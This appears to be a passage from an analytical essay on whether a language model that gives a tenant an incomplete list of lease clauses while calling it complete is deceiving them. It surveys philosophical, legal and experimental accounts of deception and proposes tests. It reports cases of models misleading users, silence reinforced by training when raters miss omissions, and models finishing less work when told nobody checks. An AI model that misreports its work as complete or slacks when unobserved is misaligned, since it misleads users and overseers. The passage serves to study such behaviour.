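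In one of their examples, a model acting as a company's assistant was asked to write positive comments about the company's electric vehicles. When an auditor later asked it to report any unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The original study called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may never have interpreted the request as unethical. Similarly, the tenant's model may never have registered the gap.

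They do not reject mental terms altogether. They say deception requires a system to privately maintain an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone, and they advise caution where experiments have not established both. An incompleteness signal could help establish that the system has such a representation, but only if experiments had ruled out simpler explanations for the signal, such as the length of the list.

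### Three versions of the lease model

Suppose three models give the tenant the same nine clauses and the same closing sentence. In the first, a probe can decode that clauses are missing, but the signal doesn't affect the model's behavior. In the second, the signal lowers the model's confidence that the list is complete from 95% to 70%, but the model still answers "yes" when asked whether it is complete. The third names the missing clauses when the tenant asks whether anything is missing.

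| Account | Gap only decodable | Gap lowers confidence | Model names the clauses when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Levinstein | No belief, because the model does not use the signal | Possibly a degree of belief, if the other conditions hold | Depends on what the model represented before the question |
| Stich | No belief | Subdoxastic, unless the doubt can feed many inferences | A belief now, but perhaps not when the list ended |
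| Block | No access | Access only if the model can reason from the doubt | Access now, but perhaps not when the list ended |
| Dispositional and interpretationist views | No belief | A degree of doubt | Supports knowledge, if other behaviour fits |

The first model is a counterexample to premise 2 on every account in the table. Its signal is not even "subdoxastic" in Stich's sense, because subdoxastic states help to produce beliefs and this signal does not.

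The second model shows that a signal can affect a belief without amounting to knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a statement by the probabilities it gives to agreeing and disagreeing when asked whether the statement is true:

credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If the model assigns a 56% probability to agreeing that the list is complete, 24% to disagreeing and 20% to other replies, its credence that the list is complete is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. A person who was 70% sure that a list was complete would have doubts but would not know that it was incomplete. The formula also measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", so it would fail for a model whose answers contradicted its beliefs.

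The third model has the best claim to knowledge, but its answer comes after a question that may have changed what it represents.

### When the question starts a search

Stich describes an experiment in which men compared two almost identical photographs of a woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found the retouched photograph more attractive but could not say why. Some of them might have noticed the difference if asked about the pupils. Stich contrasts this with asking someone for their mother's maiden name, which brings to mind a belief they already had. The question about the pupils starts a process that forms a new belief, perhaps with help from the earlier subdoxastic state.

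The tenant's question could do the same. The model can reread the schedule, find the termination clause there and see that its own list lacks it. It may recall the clause from the standard terms only because the question gives it a new cue. To name the clause in the amendment, it must first open the file. A correct answer shows that the model can find the missing clause, but not that it had registered the gap before the question. Even if the model had known a standard clause all along, as people know a maiden name, it might not have compared that clause with its list until the tenant asked.

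Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning after a question can substantially change a model's apparent belief. For each of 30 cases per area, they had two models produce five passages of reasoning, then sampled five probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in the estimates for the same case depended on which passage preceded them. A model that reasons about the tenant's question may therefore form a belief it did not hold when it ended the list. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation.

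A defender of the dispositional view could reply that people work out many answers only when asked. Someone who has never compared 48 with 31 still seems to know which is larger. But being able to find an answer isn't always enough for knowing it. A proofreader who misses a spelling mistake on the first reading did not know about it then, even if they would find it on a second. The dispositional view can accommodate this because it considers the whole pattern of behaviour. If a model ends its search and writes "These are the termination clauses", that counts against saying it knew about the gap, unless the model was concealing the gap.

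Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Experiments may not resolve those disagreements, but they can show whether a correct reply depends on something the model represented earlier.

A first step is to ask "Is anything missing?" after complete lists too, because the question hints at an answer. Models asked to correct complete lists often add to them. Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar problem in the ape-language project, which collapsed partly because trainers had unknowingly prompted the chimpanzee Nim to make the right signs.

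The experimenter could then prevent the question and the reply from attending to the lease, so the model could not reread it. If the model still identified incomplete lists, the information must have been in the hidden states of the list or of the text after it. But those states might hold the two clause counts separately, and the model might compare them only when asked. Removing the incompleteness signal from the end of the list would not show whether the model had already compared the counts, because the removal could also disrupt a later comparison.

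Evidence that the signal affected the model's behavior before the question was asked would be stronger. If the same signal made the model less likely to stop after nine clauses and also affected its later reply, the model would have been using the signal when it wrote the list. An experimenter could then test whether the signal also influenced other decisions that depended on the list being complete.

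## Whether a registered omission is still unintentional

Even if an experiment showed that a model knew its list was incomplete when it wrote "These are the termination clauses," concluding that it left something out intentionally would still require the last premise of the three-premise argument, that anyone who knowingly presents an incomplete answer as complete omits the missing part intentionally.

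That premise is false as stated because it treats two omissions as one. The model leaves three clauses off the list, and it also leaves out a warning that the list may be incomplete. Suppose the amendment file is corrupted, and the model tries to open it, fails, and writes the closing sentence anyway. It may have intentionally left out any mention of the failure, but it did not intentionally leave out a clause it could not read.

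The two omissions, first of the clause and then of a warning about it, also happen at different times. A model that skips a clause early and registers the gap only at the end of its list cannot have skipped it because of that signal. The signal can affect only what the model does next, such as searching again, adding a warning or writing the closing sentence. The harder question is therefore whether the model omits the warning intentionally.

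### What makes an omission intentional

Randolph Clarke, in *Negative Agency*, distinguishes unwitting omissions from refraining. Someone who forgets to buy milk on the way home omits it unwittingly. They ought to buy it, can buy it and believe they can, but they don't, and they are unaware that they aren't doing so. Someone who resists a chocolate is aware of not taking it and intends not to. That intention keeps them from taking it, though they remain free to change their mind, and they need not do anything else to refrain.

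Being aware of an omission does not replace intending it. In *Omissions*, a review of Clarke's book of the same name, Nelkin and Rickless report that for Clarke, even wanting not to act while being aware that one is not acting is not enough to make an omission intentional. On this account, a model could know that its answer lacks a warning, say nothing, and still not omit the warning intentionally.

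However, the intention need not be to omit something. In one of Clarke's examples, a walker at a fork intends to take the shorter left-hand path and realises that this means missing the scenery on the right. The walker intentionally does not take the right-hand path. Similarly, a model that intended to finish its answer immediately, and was aware that this left out a warning, might omit the warning intentionally without planning to hide the gap.

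For an omission to be intentional, the intention must also influence what happens next. Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, imagines Diana, who decides not to save a drowning child and then walks over for a better view. Clarke judges that her omission is not intentional if a chip in her brain happens to cause everything she thinks and does after the decision.

Shepherd, in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, finds this requirement too loose, because an intention can cause a later thought without explaining why the person's behaviour matches the intention. Shepherd instead requires the intention to cause a disposition not to act. Experimenters could look for such a disposition in a model by checking whether it withholds the warning across many versions of the request.

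Paprzycka's *When an Action is an Intentional Omission* offers the best support for the premise. On the account it uses, people intentionally omit something if they should do it, can do it, do not do it, and are aware of all three facts. They need not intend the omission. For example, a taxpayer who starts the forms but spends the day reading a novel, knowing the deadline will pass, intentionally omits to file. If the taxpayer instead has a heart attack halfway through the forms, the omission is not intentional, arguably because they can no longer file.

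Paprzycka applies this account to a survey by Joshua Knobe. In the survey's story, a company chairman approves a profitable programme that will harm the environment, saying he does not care about the harm. Of the people who read this, 82% agreed that he harmed the environment intentionally. In a version where the programme would help the environment, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. Paprzycka suggests that people judge the harm intentional because the chairman knowingly failed in a duty to avoid it. But the survey records how people use the word "intentionally", and they may use it partly to express blame.

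Even on Paprzycka's account, an incompleteness signal provides only part of the required awareness. The model would also have to be aware that it should and could warn the tenant.

### Intended and foreseen effects

Much of this disagreement concerns effects that someone expects but does not aim at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, but the loss of the car is a side effect. Omissions can be side effects too. Shepherd describes Jack, who promises to water someone's plants but goes skiing, foreseeing that the plants will go without water. Shepherd leaves open whether Jack's omission is intentional.

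Criminal law can hold people responsible for foreseen results without calling them intended. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four mental states. The table applies them to one result, the tenant's false belief that nothing is missing.

| Mental state | What it requires | In the lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to cause the result | The model stays silent so that the tenant will think the list is complete |
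| Knowledge | Practical certainty that the result will follow | The model stays silent to be brief, practically certain that this will mislead the tenant |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The model is aware that the list may well be incomplete and ignores this |
| Negligence | Failure to be aware of such a risk when one should be | The model does not register a risk that it should have registered |

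The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses "intentionally" where the Code has "purposely" and lists "knowingly" separately. In that legal sense, knowing that one's silence will mislead someone is not enough to make the deception intentional.

The Code also generally limits liability for pure omissions to cases where the law imposes a duty to act. That limit matters less here because the model also writes a false sentence. The Code applies to people, so for a language model its categories serve only as a scale of awareness and aim.

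### Intention and deception in causal models

Ward and colleagues turn the example of Bob into a test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

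The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes in Y fixed as they would be under π]

Here U is the agent's utility and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds and no smaller set satisfies it. The second requirement excludes side effects while letting an agent act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. She intends all three, but not the newsletter the charity sends her as a result.

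A related paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which Ward also co-wrote, builds a definition of deception on this idea. According to Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, one agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent falsely believes the statement.
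3. The first agent does not believe it.

They define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.

Their example is a small war game. An agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the agent knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak agent. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent's best strategy is to attack only if the agent retreats.

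| Agent's policy | Points when strong | Points when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Bluffing works slightly better for the agent than honesty, but honesty would work best if the opponent were certain not to attack. The bluffing agent therefore intends to prevent the attack. When the agent is weak, the opponent believes it is strong but the agent does not, so the bluff counts as deception.

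The tenant's case can have the same structure. Suppose a model gains 2 points if the tenant accepts its list as complete and 1 point for giving an accurate warning, but a warning stops the tenant from accepting the list. The model stays silent because silence earns 2 points and a warning earns 1. If the tenant were certain to accept the list anyway, a warning would earn 3 points and the model would give one, so its silence is intended to make the tenant accept. Now suppose another model writes the same nine clauses and closing sentence, but gains nothing from acceptance and 1 point for keeping its answer short. It would stay silent even if acceptance were guaranteed, so the tenant's false belief is only a side effect.

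The definition of deception covers indifference to the truth as well as lying, so it includes some models that have no incompleteness signal. Suppose a model would write the closing sentence even after someone told it that a clause was missing. By the behavioural definition, it does not believe that its list is complete, because learning otherwise would not change what it does. If it also aims to have the tenant accept the list, it counts as deceiving the tenant.

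Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help.

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. They also caution that the approach treats a model as an agent that adapts almost optimally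 to changes, and that it is unclear how far language models fit this description.

### Definitions that need no intention

Researchers can also define deception without deciding what a model intends. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapt a definition from research on animal behaviour. They count an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available in the model's training data or prompt, and if misleading a trusting reader would help the model carry out its instructions.

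The clause in the lease's schedule meets the first condition because its text was in the prompt, but the clause in the unopened amendment does not. If the model's only instruction is to list the clauses, both fail the second condition, since misleading the tenant does not help with that task. They might meet it if the prompt also told the model to get the tenant's approval. None of this depends on whether the model registered the gap, so the definition is useful for counting misleading answers but not for finding out what happened inside the model.

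*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter coding scheme. A judge model, GPT-5-Nano, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer. It should call a response deceptive only if it can identify who would be misled, what they would falsely believe, and what evidence suggests the response is deliberately misleading rather than mistaken.

The scheme excludes "benign omission", such as shortening an answer, leaving out irrelevant details or protecting private information. The tenant's list does not fit that exclusion well, because the missing clauses matter. But it would probably count as an ordinary error, which the scheme also excludes, unless the model's reasoning showed that it had noticed the gap and hidden it. A verdict of "not deceptive" therefore means that the judge lacked evidence of an attempt to mislead. The model may still have registered internally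 that its answer was incomplete.

Judges disagree even with explicit criteria. GPT-5-Nano matched human labels well, with an F1 of 0.92 on deceptive responses, but agreed with three other judge models on only 70–82% of responses.

### Four versions of the lease model

Four models could give the tenant the same nine clauses and the same closing sentence for different reasons. The first has no incompleteness signal. The second has a signal that nothing in the model uses. The third has an "outweighed" signal, which makes a warning more likely but has less effect than the model's tendency to produce finished-looking answers. The fourth has a "silencing" signal, which makes a warning less likely.

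The table gives each account's verdict on the missing warning.

| Account | No signal | Unused signal | Outweighed signal | Silencing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Unwitting | Unwitting, because the model is unaware of the gap | Intentional only if the model intends to finish and knows that this leaves out a warning | Intentional if the signal works through an intention |
| Paprzycka | Not intentional | Not intentional | Intentional if the model knows of the gap and knows that it should and could warn the tenant | Intentional on the same conditions |
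| Model Penal Code | Negligence at most | Negligence at most | Recklessness if the signal amounts to awareness of the risk, otherwise negligence | Purpose if the model aims to mislead, knowledge if it is practically certain that it will |
| Sahbane and colleagues | Not deception if the model would correct the list on learning of the gap | The same | Deception if the model is silent to win the tenant's acceptance and does not believe the list is complete | Deception on the same conditions |
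| Taylor and Bergen | Depends on the truth available and the prompt's goals | The same | The same | The same |
| Asad and colleagues | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive without evidence of an attempt to mislead | Deceptive if the reasoning or answer shows such an attempt |

The verdicts on the model with no signal are the least controversial, but ignorance can be deliberate. A driver who avoids looking at the fuel gauge may not know that the tank is empty, but has chosen not to find out. Similarly, if a model ended its search early to avoid finding more clauses, it would leave out the warning unwittingly, but it would have stopped searching deliberately.

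An experimenter can show only that a seemingly unused signal had no effect in the situations tested. If something in the model were blocking the signal, as in the exception Stich allows, the model would be more like one with a silencing signal.

With the silencing signal, information about the gap helps cause the silence, but this doesn't show that the silence is intentional. A lecturer who notices a mistake, for example, may be too embarrassed to speak. Likewise, training might have linked the signal directly to dropping caveats. Even if the model intends the silence, it may not intend the false belief that results. Claude Opus 4.5's silence about planted search results, for instance, probably came from training to ignore suspicious text.

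### Negligence, recklessness or indifference

A model is hardest to classify when it registers that its answer is incomplete but other influences on its output outweigh that signal. It then resembles a taxpayer who knows their return is due but reads a novel because that is more appealing. The comparison holds only if the model is aware of the omission much as the taxpayer is aware of the unfinished return.

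If the signal affects token probabilities but the model can't reason from it, negligence is the closer match. Nelkin and Rickless describe Clarke's conditions for blaming someone for an unwitting omission. The person must be free to act, and their lack of awareness must fall below a cognitive standard that applies to them, given their abilities and situation. A model that finds all twelve clauses when told to check each provision is able to do better.

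Nelkin and Rickless question how to set that standard. If it depends on a person's own past success, someone with a good memory who rarely uses it will face a standard so low that almost anyone could meet it. By the same reasoning, a model that always left lists unfinished would never be negligent.

Recklessness fits better if the model can reason from its doubt. The model described earlier was 70% sure its list was complete, so it does not meet the Code's standard for "knowledge". But a 30% chance that the list is incomplete is a substantial risk if the tenant will rely on it to end a lease, and the model disregards that risk when it ends its answer without a caveat.

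A registered omission may also be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit. His essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars, who keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. That indifference fits a model better when its signal of incompleteness has no effect on what it writes. If the signal has some influence but is outweighed, the model is at most partly indifferent. Frankfurt's bullshitter also has an aim, such as making an impression, and a model with a habit of sounding finished may not have one.

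### Silence with a function but no plan

Training can favour misleading silence even if nothing in the model aims to mislead. Suppose human raters give 10 points to a list that looks complete, 7 points to an incomplete list with an honest warning, and 0 points if they catch a false claim of completeness. If they catch a share c of the false claims, such a claim earns on average

10 × (1 − c)

This is more than 7 when the raters catch fewer than 30% of the false claims. Training on their scores would then reinforce the closing sentence, even if the model has no representation of the raters or their mistakes.

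Biologists often explain the functions of traits in a similar way. A moth's eyespots can have the function of scaring off predators if they helped earlier moths survive, although no moth planned the effect. In the same sense, a model's closing sentence could have the function of making readers think nothing is missing. The signal might even become part of the mechanism if training led the model to drop its caveats when the signal was strong.

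However, a sentence can mislead readers without that being its function. If raters mostly rewarded the closing sentence on lists that were complete, its function may be to tell readers truthfully that the list is finished, and on the nine-clause list it would be failing to do so.

Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end. By the test of intention, the agent had never intended to get the coin. Similarly, a model trained on answers that were complete and also looked finished might have learned only to make its answers look finished.

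An experiment could separate these possibilities by training two copies of a model on the same requests. Raters would check the first copy's answers against the full lease but judge the second copy's answers without seeing it. If only the second copy learned to write closing sentences after incomplete lists, the habit would have come from omissions that raters missed, which would support the view that its function is to mislead. A developer who knew that its raters missed most omissions and ignored this would more plausibly be reckless than the model would.

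### Tests that separate the versions

The tests should use the matched lists proposed earlier, which are written in advance so that the model decides only how to end them. If the model wrote the lists itself, a change in the prompt might make it find more clauses, which would not measure its willingness to disclose a gap.

The most direct test is to suppress the signal by removing its direction from the hidden states. Its effect on silence can be written as

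log-odds of silence = b + w × s

Here s is 1 when the signal is present and 0 otherwise, w is the signal's effect, and b combines all other influences. The table shows how three different models could stay silent after 88% of incomplete lists.

| Signal | b | w | Silence with the signal | Silence after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Outweighed | 4 | −2 | 88% | 98% |
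| Silencing | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |

Suppressing the signal has no effect on the first model, makes warnings rarer in the second and makes them more common in the third. Patching the signal into complete lists should make warnings more common in the second model and rarer in the third.

The test can miss some silencing signals. The third model adds a general caveat to half of its lists when the signal is absent, but another model might normally write "These are the termination clauses" without a caveat. It would do the same after suppression, because it would no longer register the omission. To test such a model, experimenters would have to leave the signal in place and suppress whatever connects it to the silence.

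A different test removes the benefit of seeming complete. Taylor and Bergen ran a similar test on 18 language models in two-player games. Each model chose an action, then wrote a message that could tell the other player which action it had chosen. In one condition, misleading the other player could win points. In others, every outcome was worth zero, or the other player had already moved, so the message could not affect the result. Every model misrepresented its action in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when it could benefit them.

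For the lease, the prompt could say that the tenant has already accepted the list and will not reconsider. A model that stays silent to get the list accepted should then warn more often, while a model that sounds finished out of habit should change little. If the model has several reasons for silence, as Alice has for donating, the experimenter may have to remove several benefits at once.

The prompt also needs a control, because an added sentence can change more than the outcome it mentions, as GPT-4's refusal to translate the bomb-making instructions shows. Ward and colleagues used a control when they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation once the user had said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple". In the lease test, the control could be a sentence saying that the tenant has already paid this month's rent.

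Experimenters could also vary whether the model expects anyone to check its answer. One prompt would say that a lawyer will compare the list with the lease, and another would say that nobody will. If the model is trying to make its answer seem complete, it has more reason to disclose a gap when a lawyer is likely to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* trained models to finish only about 25–60% of a list when told that nobody reviews their output. These models learned this from examples, so sensitivity to checking does not by itself show that a model has a plan.

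An experimenter can distinguish an aim from a conditional habit by changing which action achieves the aim. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey". The experimenter could similarly state in the lease prompt that the tenant distrusts any list without a warning and won't accept it. A model that aims for acceptance should then add warnings, even to complete lists, whereas a model that has only learned to sound finished should go on writing "These are the termination clauses."
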